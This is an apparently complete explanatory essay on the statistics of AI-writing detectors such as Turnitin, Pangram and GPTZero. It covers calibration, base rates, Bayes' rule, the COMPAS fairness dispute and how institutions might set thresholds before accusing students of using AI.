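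This objection is stronger against the rule than against its enforcement. The rule forbids what type C authors do, so their papers are not false positives under it. The organisers concede that they often cannot tell responsible heavy users from irresponsible ones, and say that the research community should not have to bear the burden of finer distinctions. Jessica has some sympathy for the organisers. She worries that authors will put effort into avoiding dashes instead of thinking, but considers the flood of questionable papers the bigger threat for now. One of her readers is less forgiving, and notes that even one false positive in 10,000 is a lot to someone whose career depends on the paper.

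Other critics doubt that the percentage measures what share of a text is AI-written. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer says he spliced human and machine writing together in dozens of trials and only ever got 100% human or 100% AI. This may be partly because Pangram cannot separate human and machine text word by word or sentence by sentence. Emi and colleagues put its resolution at about 75 words and say it merges neighbouring windows with similar results. The problem seems much smaller for long documents, since about 42% of the NeurIPS submissions scored at least 50% but less than 100% with the default windows.

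### Turnitin's percentage and its missing values

Turnitin's score is also a share, but only of the document's "qualifying text", which is long-form prose. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* describes the score as the percentage of this text that AI likely generated. The percentage therefore need not be a share of the entire submission, as Turnitin points out in its guide to another product. If a 2,000-word report contains 800 words of prose and 1,200 words of bullet points, a score of 50% refers to 400 words, a fifth of the report.

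A score of 60% means that Turnitin's model judged 60% of the prose to be probably machine-written. It doesn't give the chance that the student used AI, or the chance that the model is right about any one sentence.

Turnitin replaces any score from 1% to 19% with an asterisk and highlights no passages in that range. Its tests found more false positives there, presumably because a few misclassified sentences are enough to produce a low score, while a high one needs many. The precaution is sensible, but the report shows a zero as 0%, so a reader who sees an asterisk can tell that the score was above zero. An essay that moves from 19% to 20% also goes from having no visible evidence against it to having a number and highlighted text.

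The scores that Turnitin does show do not accurately measure the share of machine-written text either. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a study by Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also founded an AI company. He submitted 81 essays with known amounts of machine-written text. Turnitin flagged none of the entirely human ones. Its scores were often too high for essays that were 15% to 40% machine-written, and consistently too low for those that were 70% to 100% machine-written.

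Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, replied that the scores "move in the right direction", with more AI writing leading to higher scores. He also said that a small set of artificially mixed essays may not resemble real submissions, which is fair. But Johnston was defending the order of the scores, while Atamhenwan had complained about their values, which can be wrong even when the order is right.

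### When a score of 0.8 means 80%

For scores that stand for probabilities, statisticians call agreement between the values and reality calibration. Let S be the score, and let Y be 1 if a case belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. The score is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every value s that the score can take. Among all cases with a score of 0.8, then, 80% belong to the class. Nobody can check this on a single essay, because its author either used a machine or didn't. And since few essays share exactly the same score, analysts sort them into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the observed frequency. Here is an invented example with 1,000 essays whose authorship is known.

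| Range of scores | Average score | Essays | Machine-written | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 70 | 42 | 60% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.95 | 150 | 105 | 70% |

The scores are too high in every bin. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of essays in its bin. Here it is about 9 percentage points, but the gap is 25 points in the top bin, where the accusations come from. A lecturer who took a score of 0.95 at face value would expect to be wrong about one student in twenty, when she would actually be wrong about six.

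The same detector ranks essays fairly well. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written essay scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, counting ties as half. If all essays in a bin count as tied, the AUC for this table is 0.85. Halving every score would make the numbers mean something quite different but leave the AUC at 0.85, because the order would not change.

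Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. Of the 1,000 essays, 229 are machine-written, so a program that gave every essay a score of 0.229 would be perfectly calibrated. But it couldn't rank the essays at all, and its AUC would be 0.5. Someone who only has time to read the 50 most suspicious essays needs good ranking, but someone deciding whether one suspicious essay justifies an accusation needs the score to be a reliable probability, which a high AUC doesn't guarantee.

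### Why raw outputs need correcting

Most modern detectors are neural networks whose last layer usually converts raw outputs (called logits) into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the classes. These numbers have the form of probabilities, but the conversion does not ensure that they match observed frequencies.

Up to a point, training pushes a network's outputs toward the true probabilities, because the usual penalty is smallest, on average, when the outputs match them. But a large network may come to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, and training can then keep lowering the penalty on them by moving the outputs closer to 0 and 1. The network will be just as confident about new cases, where it makes more mistakes.

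Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the image classifiers of the time were far more accurate than a small network from the 1990s but much worse calibrated, and usually overconfident. But Minderer and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that some newer image classifiers were well calibrated without any correction, so calibration has to be measured for each system.

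The makers of text detectors may also shift the outputs on purpose. Emi and colleagues say that Pangram 3.1 uses "calibration" to make false positives five times less likely than false negatives, and adjusts the logits further to avoid false accusations. This different kind of calibration tunes the balance between two kinds of error, which is reasonable for a detector company to do, but it doesn't justify reading the result as a probability. For Pangram 4, eesel AI quotes a warning that the confidence rating "is not a calibrated probability estimate". "High" confidence means that the model strongly favoured one answer, and the user still has to find out how often such answers are right.

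Recalibration can repair many scores without retraining the classifier. The analyst needs a set of labelled cases that played no part in training, and fits a function from the old scores to the observed frequencies. The simplest method replaces each score with the frequency in its bin, so that 0.95 in the table becomes 0.70. Platt scaling, which Coston used to make scores comparable, fits an S-shaped curve instead:

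q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Here z is the logit, q is the corrected probability, and a and b are the two numbers to fit. Guo and colleagues recommended a simpler version called temperature scaling, which divides z by a single number T and leaves out b. It worked very well on their overconfident networks.

Temperature scaling would not work on the essays in the table, because their scores all need to come down and a T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, which is an improvement, but a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25, when only 5% of those essays are machine-written. Platt scaling can lower all the scores because b shifts the whole curve. None of these methods can supply information that the classifier never had, and the ranking stays the same as long as the fitted function keeps rising.

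Getting the right data is usually harder than fitting the curve. The table's top bin holds 150 essays, so its frequency of 70% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. If the bin held only ten essays, seven of them machine-written, the true frequency could be from roughly 35% to 93%. A university would also need to know who really wrote each essay. It can't use only its past misconduct cases, because those are mostly essays a detector had already flagged. The essays also have to resemble those the score will be used on, since a correction fitted to one population can fail in another.

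### One student, several correct probabilities

Suppose a university does all this and its detector is perfectly calibrated. If a student's essay scores 0.8, is there an 80% chance that she used a machine?

A calibrated score of 0.8 means an 80% probability for someone who knows only the score. Suppose that 1,000 essays scored 0.8 and 800 of them were machine-written. Half of the 1,000 came from an online course, where 450 were machine-written, and half from a course with supervised drafting, where 350 were. A lecturer who knows that an essay came from the online course should put the probability that it was machine-written at 90%, and one who knows that it came from the supervised course should put it at 70%. The score is calibrated across all 1,000 essays, but both lecturers would be wrong to use it unchanged.

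A person belongs to many groups at once, and the frequency of an outcome differs between them. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hardt and Recht reproduce the life table that the astronomer Edmund Halley published in 1693 for the city of Breslau, and describe how he used it to price annuities, which pay a yearly sum for as long as the buyer lives. The table has 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, so a 40-year-old had about a 2% chance of dying within the year. At 70 the chance was nearly 8%. A price based on the average for the whole population can therefore be wrong for almost every buyer. The English government was charging everyone the same price, which was too low for the young and too high for the old.

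Halley's 2% could also be revised for a particular 40-year-old. A doctor who knew that the man had tuberculosis would have given a much higher figure, but that would not have shown that Halley had made a mistake.

A narrower group fits the person better but has fewer cases from which to estimate a frequency. There may be thousands of essays with a score of 0.8, a few dozen from the same course, and two by students who also write in a second language and use a grammar checker. The group that fits the student perfectly contains only her, so it has no usable frequency. Someone has to decide which features matter and how narrow the group can be while still having enough data, and calibration doesn't settle that decision.

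### COMPAS and the two kinds of equal treatment

The most famous dispute about what a score means concerns COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants. It ranks defendants from 1 to 10 against a comparison group. A score of 8 means that a defendant ranks above roughly 70% of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, which compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. The table shows their figures, with a score of 5 or more counted as a flag.

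| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica argued that the score was biased against Black defendants. Mistaken flags harm defendants who do not go on to reoffend, and in this group the score had flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants.

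Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a flag meant much the same thing for both groups. About six in ten flagged defendants reoffended, whatever their race, and the score ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. Northpointe argued that this was the comparison that mattered, because a judge sees the score but does not know who will reoffend. If 63% of flagged defendants in one group had reoffended and only 40% in the other, judges who treated all flagged defendants alike would have been treating different risks as the same.

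Both sides had their figures right, and a little algebra shows why the figures could not have agreed. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

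FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

A difference in base rates alone can give two groups different false positive rates. Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people, so that in each group 60% of the people it flags reoffend and it misses 35% of reoffenders. In a group with a base rate of 50%, the score wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 43%. In a group with a base rate of 35%, it wrongly flags about 152 of 650, or 23%.

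Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If two groups have different base rates and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both, the groups cannot have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and its core takes only a few lines. Let y be the average score of the people in a group who reoffend and x the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

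p = py + (1 − p)x

It follows that p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If two groups have the same x and y, they must also have the same base rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1, so the fraction is undefined.

These results show that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated in every group and also have the same error rates in every group. So a gap in false-positive rates does not prove that a score is miscalibrated, and showing that the score is calibrated does not answer an objection to the gap. Whether calibration or equal error rates matter more is a moral question, and the answer is probably different for a judge deciding on detention than for an agency offering voluntary help.

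The gap in Broward County also didn't have to be so large. A court could equalise the false-positive rates by using a different threshold for each group, if it accepted that a flag would then mean something different in each. Better prediction would also narrow the gap. If PPV in the example rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the false-positive rates would fall to about 7% and 4%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to just over three.

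The algebra also takes the base rates as given. ProPublica's data recorded new criminal charges, not crimes. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. In that case, a score can be perfectly calibrated to charges and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

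## From a flag to a probability, and from a probability to a decision

When a detector flags an essay, the lecturer wants to know how likely it is that a machine wrote it. She can calculate that probability with Bayes' rule if she knows the detector's error rates and the share of her students' essays that are machine-written. She then has to decide whether the probability is high enough to act on.

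### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let M stand for "a machine wrote the essay", H for "a human wrote it" and F for "the detector flagged it". Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after a flag:

P(M | F) = P(F | M) × P(M) / P(F)

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / P(F)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels P(F) and leaves

P(M | F) / P(H | F) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(F | M) / P(F | H)]

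The posterior odds (the odds after the flag) equal the prior odds (the odds before it) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio measures how strongly a flag points towards a machine. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 90.

Suppose a university runs this detector on 10,000 essays, of which 5% are machine-written. The prior odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 90 gives posterior odds of about 4.7 to 1, or an 83% probability that a flagged essay is machine-written. Counting essays gives the same answer. The detector flags 450 of the 500 machine-written essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so 450 of its 545 flags are right.

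If only 0.5% of the essays are machine-written, the detector flags 45 of the 50 machine-written essays and about 100 of the 9,950 human ones. Only 31% of its flags are then right, although the detector is the same. If its false-positive rate were 0.01%, which is nearer to what Pangram claims, the likelihood ratio would be 9,000. The detector would flag about one human essay alongside the 45 machine-written ones, and 98% of its flags would be right.

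Schnell (2026) does the same calculation in *Who Wrote This?* for a weaker detector, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. For each of the three detectors, the table shows the probability that a flag is right.

| Machine-written share of essays | Sensitivity 95%, false-positive rate 5% | Sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 1% | Sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
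| 0.5% | 9% | 31% | 98% |
| 1% | 16% | 48% | 99% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A flag is more likely right than wrong if the prior odds that an essay is machine-written exceed one divided by the likelihood ratio. For a sensitive detector, this means roughly that the base rate must exceed the false-positive rate. Critics often object that most flags are false when cheating is rare, but how rare it must be depends on the detector. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the break-even base rate is about 1.1%. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it is about one essay in 9,000, and few universities can now believe that machine-written essays are that rare. The objection therefore has little force against the second detector, provided that the 0.01% rate holds for the essay in question.

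The rule also shows how to move a probability from one setting to another. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and machine texts need not give correct probabilities in a classroom with a different mix. Suppose such a detector gives an essay a 98% probability, or odds of 49 to 1. The prior odds in the calibration set were even, so 49 is also the likelihood ratio. In a class where 5% of essays are machine-written, the 98% should become 72%, and where 0.5% are, it should become 20%. (This assumes that only the mix has changed, and that each kind of essay reads much as it did in the calibration set.)

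No likelihood ratio, however large, can make a lecturer certain that an essay is AI-written. Schnell shows that a posterior probability of exactly 100% requires it to be impossible for a human to have written the essay, not just unlikely because the prose is unusually polished or predictable. So a detector's "100% AI" cannot be a literal probability unless its makers are willing to claim that no human could have written those words.

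### The prosecutor's fallacy

The probability that a flagged student is innocent, meaning that no machine wrote the essay, was 17% in the first example and 69% in the second. A lecturer might think it is only 1%, because the detector flags 1% of human-written essays, but this confuses P(innocent | flag) with P(flag | innocent).

In court this mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a forensic test matches the culprit and one innocent person in a million, and it matches the defendant. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by putting the chance of innocence at one in a million. In a city of five million people, about five innocent residents would also match, so without other evidence the chance that the defendant is the culprit is only about one in six.

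The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the test is worthless because five other people match. The test has narrowed five million suspects to about six. In the same way, a flag that raises the probability of machine writing from 0.5% to 31% is strong evidence, even though the student is still probably innocent.

Even vendors can mix up the two probabilities. Seven weeks after launching its detector, Turnitin (2023) reported one "false positive rate" for documents and another for sentences. The document rate, under 1%, was the share of human-written documents that the detector flagged. Customers had asked for the equivalent rate for sentences, the chance that the detector highlights a human-written sentence. Turnitin gave a figure of about 4% but described it as the share of highlighted sentences that are human-written.

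That share depends on how much machine-written text the test documents contained, so a lecturer cannot assume it holds for a particular essay. If a student wrote every word herself, every sentence the detector highlights in her essay is human-written, and the share is 100%. Turnitin's breakdown supports this reading. About 90% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were within three sentences of AI writing, so most came from documents that contained some.

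### The Washington State memo

In February 2026 Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector. The university's vice provost gave instructors three reasons in a memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026): the detector produced too many false positives, the resulting accusations were causing students distress and anger, and students could not see the detector's report before their instructors did.

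Davis estimated the number of false positives. The university had used Turnitin on 148,547 assessments in the autumn of 2024, so even a false-positive rate of 1%, the lower end of the range he attributes to Turnitin, would mean about 1,485 false flags.

This estimate applies the false-positive rate to every assessment, but the rate holds only for human-written ones. If 5% of the assessments were machine-written, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,411, and if half were, about 743. The correction is small unless machine writing is very common, so Davis's point about scale still holds. Over a thousand students a term could face suspicion for work they did themselves, which is a serious harm even if the detector is otherwise good.

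But an instructor cannot tell how far to trust a flag from the number of false flags alone, because that also depends on how many flags were right. Suppose the detector catches 90% of machine-written work. If 5% of the assessments were machine-written, it would have produced about 6,685 correct flags alongside the 1,411 false ones, so 83% of its flags would have been right. If 0.5% were machine-written, it would have produced almost as many false flags, about 1,478, but only about 668 correct ones, so 31% would have been right.

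Davis also reported that 33% of the hearing board's cases about inappropriate AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted the detector's result without any other evidence. This figure is better evidence of how instructors relied on detectors than of how often detectors are wrong, because the board ruled only that the evidence was insufficient. Some of the students may well have used AI. University policy does not allow a detector's result to be the only evidence in a case, and Davis said that the policy would continue.

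### Estimating the base rate

Nobody at Washington State knew how many of the assessments were machine-written, and few universities know this about their own students. Past misconduct cases leave out everyone who wasn't caught, and students may not answer surveys honestly. A better starting point is often the share of all essays that the detector flags. Call this share f, the base rate p, the sensitivity Se and the false-positive rate FPR. Flags come from both kinds of essay, so

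f = p × Se + (1 − p) × FPR

which rearranges to

p = (f − FPR) / (Se − FPR)

If the detector flags 545 of 10,000 essays, the formula correctly returns a base rate of 5%. The estimate is much less reliable when the share of essays flagged, f, is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate. If f is 1.3%, the estimated base rate is 0.3% with a false-positive rate of 1%, but 0.9% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

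A simpler calculation needs neither the base rate nor the sensitivity. In the formula for P(H | F), P(H) cannot exceed 1, so

P(H | F) ≤ FPR / f

The share of flags that are false is at most the false-positive rate divided by the share of essays flagged. For the 545 flags, the limit is 18%, close to the true figure of 17%. Washington State could have calculated this limit from its total number of flags, which Davis does not give. In its 2023 update, Turnitin reported that 9.6% of 38.5 million submissions had scored above 20%. If its false-positive rate of under 1% held for all those submissions, at most about a tenth of the flags were false.

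Such figures are averages, and a particular class can be far from the average. They also go out of date. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy that prohibited AI use. GPTZero confidently labelled at most 0.3% of the essays "AI" in each year before ChatGPT, then 9% in 2023, 22% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, so a prior from 2023 would have been far too low two years later.

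A flag rate is also only as reliable as the detector that produced it. On the recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, Pangram's flag rate was about two thirds higher than GPTZero's.

Priors based on narrower groups are more specific, but some are objectionable. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of the international applicants and 39% of the domestic ones. A lecturer who used those figures as priors would need less evidence to accuse an international student than a domestic one. A university could reasonably forbid this even if the figures were accurate, just as it could forbid using a student's nationality as evidence in a hearing.

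When the base rate is uncertain, the lecturer should calculate the probability for the lowest and highest base rates she finds plausible. If she thinks that between 2% and 20% of her students' essays are machine-written, a likelihood ratio of 90 gives a probability between 65% and 96%. Reporting only the middle of that range would hide that the case could be either fairly weak or strong.

The likelihood ratio is also uncertain. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that an assessor generally doesn't know how a particular student writes, so an error rate for the whole population may not apply to that student. He also shows that any useful detector that examines a text only once must make some false accusations. The minimum rate depends on how much student writing overlaps with AI output, and it could be very low if the overlap is small. But if the false-positive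 rate for students who write like this one is 5% instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 18, and the lower end of the lecturer's range drops from 65% to 27%.

### How probable is probable enough?

Let p now be the probability that this student used a machine, C_FP the cost of punishing a student who did not, and C_FN the cost of letting off one who did. Punishing her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting her off has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Punishment is the less costly choice when

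(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The bar depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad as a missed case, the bar is 20/21, or about 95%, which the 98% flag meets but the 83% flag doesn't. Jessica applied the same rule to the NeurIPS rejections and notes that if a wrongful rejection were three times as bad as a missed case (a bar of 75%), the organisers should not have relied on the flag alone.

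No experiment can determine how much weight to give each kind of error. The weights also differ from case to case, as one of Jessica's readers objects. Wrongly expelling a student in her final year does more harm than wrongly failing her on a weekly exercise, so a university that uses the same probability threshold for both has probably set it wrongly for at least one. The rule also omits some consequences, such as how enforcement affects other students.

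Combining the rule with Bayes' rule makes the unknown base rate easier to handle. The lecturer should act if

prior odds > (C_FP / C_FN) / likelihood ratio

With a cost ratio of 20 and a likelihood ratio of 90, the prior odds have to exceed 0.22, which is a base rate of about 18%. With a likelihood ratio of 9,000, a base rate of about 0.2% is enough. The lecturer therefore only needs to know whether the base rate is above or below the threshold for the likelihood ratio in question.

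### The choice inside a default threshold

Most users never set a threshold, so the vendor's default determines how many false accusations they accept for each machine-written essay caught. Turnitin's vice-president of AI told Times Higher Education that the company deliberately misses some AI-written text to limit unfounded accusations. That policy is sensible for a company checking millions of essays, but it reflects the company's own judgement of how serious each kind of error is. A university that weighs the errors differently, or has a very different base rate, needs a different threshold.

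A poor default threshold can lead to large losses. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, call the combination of error costs and class proportions the operating condition, and compare several ways of setting a threshold when this condition varies. In one example, they averaged the losses of two simple models, A and B, over a wide range of possible costs.

| How the user sets the threshold | Loss with model A | Loss with model B |
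| --- | --- | --- |
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At a score that matches the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases put in one class matches the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A has a higher loss than B in the top two rows because its scores are poor estimates of probability. It has a lower loss in the bottom row, which uses only the ranking, because it ranks cases better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67. A buyer who tested both models at the usual threshold of 0.5 would have rejected A, which can achieve the lowest loss in the table.

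Researchers' thresholds contain cost judgements too. A common choice is the threshold that maximises sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, a quantity called Youden's J. This is the same as minimising the sum of the false-negative and false-positive rates. The expected cost per essay is

p × FNR × C_FN + (1 − p) × FPR × C_FP

where p is again the base rate and FNR the false-negative rate. The two error rates carry equal weight only if p × C_FN = (1 − p) × C_FP. At a base rate of 5%, that holds when a false accusation is one nineteenth as bad as a missed case, which is the opposite of what most universities believe.

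### A cap on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions start from the error they most want to limit. The institution sets a policy cap, meaning the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate. It then adjusts each detector's threshold until the detector meets the cap on a relevant set of texts, and compares how much machine-written text each one misses. A cap of 0.5% means the same thing for every detector, whereas a score of 0.5 does not. (The thresholds that maximised Youden's J for Pangram ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels.)

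The test used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, consisting of news articles, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novel excerpts and résumés. Four language models, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a matching set of 1,992 passages. The table shows the share of machine-written passages that each detector missed under three caps, from the model whose passages it caught most often to the one whose passages it caught least often.

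| Detector | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 1.0% to 2.1% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 7.5% to 51% | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |

Jabarian and Imas, who declare no financial interest in the outcome, found that Pangram missed at most one machine-written passage in 250 when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%.

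GPTZero probably missed 100% of machine-written passages under the 0.5% cap because of a few false positives. It wrongly flagged 0.71% of human-written passages, about 14, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and the cap allows about ten. Those 14 presumably got the same top score as most of the machine-written passages, so no threshold could exclude them without also excluding nearly all the machine-written ones. With about four fewer false positives, GPTZero would have met the cap while catching almost all the machine-written passages.

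The 0.01% column is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample had only 1,992 human passages and a single error already amounts to 0.05%. Pangram's false-positive rate under this cap was 0.05%, five times the cap. At a threshold of 0.5 it made no false positives, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Even at that rate, a sensitivity of about 98% gives a likelihood ratio of around 650. A flag would then be right 97% of the time at a base rate of 5%, and 77% of the time at 0.5%.

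Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap in education, partly because they think detectors would then be unlikely to flag writing that a student had only corrected with a program like Grammarly. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because it included no human writing that AI had lightly edited. Karr and colleagues tested abstracts that AI had polished, and found that raising Pangram's threshold made little difference.

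A 0.5% cap on the false-positive rate limits each honest student's chance of a false flag to at most one in 200 per essay, however many classmates cheat. A university can also check the cap using only old essays, without estimating the base rate. But a cap doesn't ensure that flags are usually right. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 90% of flags are right at a base rate of 5%, but only 47% are right at a base rate of 0.5%.

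A minimum posterior probability has the opposite strengths. If a university requires 95% of flags to be right, few of the students it accuses will be innocent. But the risk to an honest student then depends on how many other students cheat. In a course where half the essays are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of them can wrongly flag 4.7% of the human ones and still meet the requirement. Where 5% are machine-written, it can wrongly flag only 0.25%. An honest student in the first course could therefore face 19 times the risk of one in the second because more of her classmates cheated. A university should probably impose both limits, and discipline a student only when the detector's false positive rate is within the cap and the posterior probability is above the minimum.

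### What counts as a flag

A false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts the user treats as a flag. GPTZero labels a document "AI", "mixed" or "human" and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. A careful user might act only on a high-confidence "AI" verdict, while a suspicious one might act on any verdict except "human".

Isley and colleagues measured how much this matters. Each applicant in their study had submitted five essays. The researchers treated every essay from 2020 to 2022 as human-written (the 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release), so any flag on those essays counted as a false positive. The ranges in the table cover the three years.

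| What counts as a flag | False-positive rate per essay | Applicants with at least one false flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3% to 0.4% | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6% to 1.0% | 2.9% to 4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
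| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts raised Pangram's false-positive rate per essay more than tenfold. For GPTZero, counting them at any level of confidence raised the rate by a factor of between five and fourteen. A university that investigates "mixed" verdicts but quotes the rate for "AI" verdicts alone therefore understates its false-positive rate.

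The rates per applicant are higher because each applicant had five chances of a false flag. If the errors are independent, a rate of r per essay gives a student with n essays a probability of

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

of at least one false flag. For 1.4% and five essays that is 6.8%, close to the 6.4% that Isley and colleagues observed for GPTZero's loosest rule in 2020. A student who submits 40 essays during her degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 1% per essay, and a 0.4% chance at 0.01%. In practice errors may cluster on students with a particular style, so that fewer students get false flags but some get several.

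Isley and colleagues counted only GPTZero's confident "AI" and Pangram's "AI", the two rules that kept the average rate per applicant below 1%. In effect, they set a policy cap per person instead of per essay. A university that keeps records across a degree should do the same.

The looser rules can still be useful. GPTZero's loosest rule flagged 54% of the essays from 2025. If its false-positive rate was still no higher than 1.6%, at most about 3% of those flags were false. Using the same rule in a class where hardly anyone used AI would be reckless, because a much larger share of its flags could be false.

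### Inquiry before sanction

Instead of punishing the student or doing nothing, the lecturer could find out more by comparing the essay with the student's earlier work, asking for drafts or discussing it with her. Inquiry requires a lower probability than punishment, because a needless conversation does much less harm than a wrongful punishment. If a needless conversation is a fifth as bad as a missed case, the cost rule sets the threshold for inquiry at 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. The 31% flag and the 83% flag both exceed this, but neither reaches the 95% required for punishment.

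With these losses, a flag should lead to inquiry when the probability is between 17% and 95%. NeurIPS did something similar when it asked for the version histories of 123 papers. Turnitin also tells educators to use its score to start a conversation with the student.

Schnell explains why a conversation can succeed where a detector can't. A finished essay is fixed evidence, but a lecturer can choose each question based on the last answer. She might ask why the student picked a certain example, or how the argument would change under a new assumption. Nerves or weak spoken English can make an honest student look guilty, but the answers are still new evidence, and the lecturer can work out how strong it has to be to reach the 95% bar. If the probability starts at 83%, the answers would have to be about four times as probable from a student who had used a machine as from one who hadn't. If it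 starts at 31%, they would have to be about 44 times as probable.

*Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on Washington State's Faculty Senate forum, reports that some instructors had been using Turnitin in this way, treating a flag as a prompt to compare an essay with the student's previous writing or look for more concrete evidence. The post objects that much of the case for cancelling the detector rested on uses the university had already banned. In its reply, the Senate agreed that faculty generally don't rely on the detector alone, but pointed to complaints from students who felt unfairly accused.

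The objection is strong on sanctions, because a ban on relying only on the detector addresses them without removing the tool. It is weaker on distress, since being questioned about cheating can upset an innocent student even if nothing follows. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a base rate of 0.5%, about 100 of the 145 students called in would have written their own essays. If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, this would be true of about one student in 46, and the case for keeping the detector as a prompt for questioning would be much stronger.

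## Whether published error rates hold for the case at hand

The calculations in the previous section mostly took the detector's error rates as given, but these can also change from one class to another.

An error rate belongs to a classifier, a threshold and a population together:

FPR(C, t, D) = P(C's score ≥ t | a human-written text from D)

Here C is the classifier, t is the threshold and D is the population of texts. A vendor who quotes an error rate of 1% has measured it for one classifier, one threshold and one population. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a classifier and the cases it now has to judge.

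A classifier's error rate for a mixed population is the average of its rates for each group, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of essays by native English speakers and 2% of essays by non-native speakers. On a test set where native speakers wrote 95% of the essays, its false-positive rate is about 0.2%. In a course where they wrote half, the rate is about 1%. The rate for non-native speakers is 2% in both cases.

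A published rate can fail to transfer in four ways:

- The cases are of a different kind, such as lab reports instead of news articles.
- The person belongs to a subgroup with its own error rate.
- The world has changed since the test, because people write differently or use newer language models.
- The vendor has changed the classifier.

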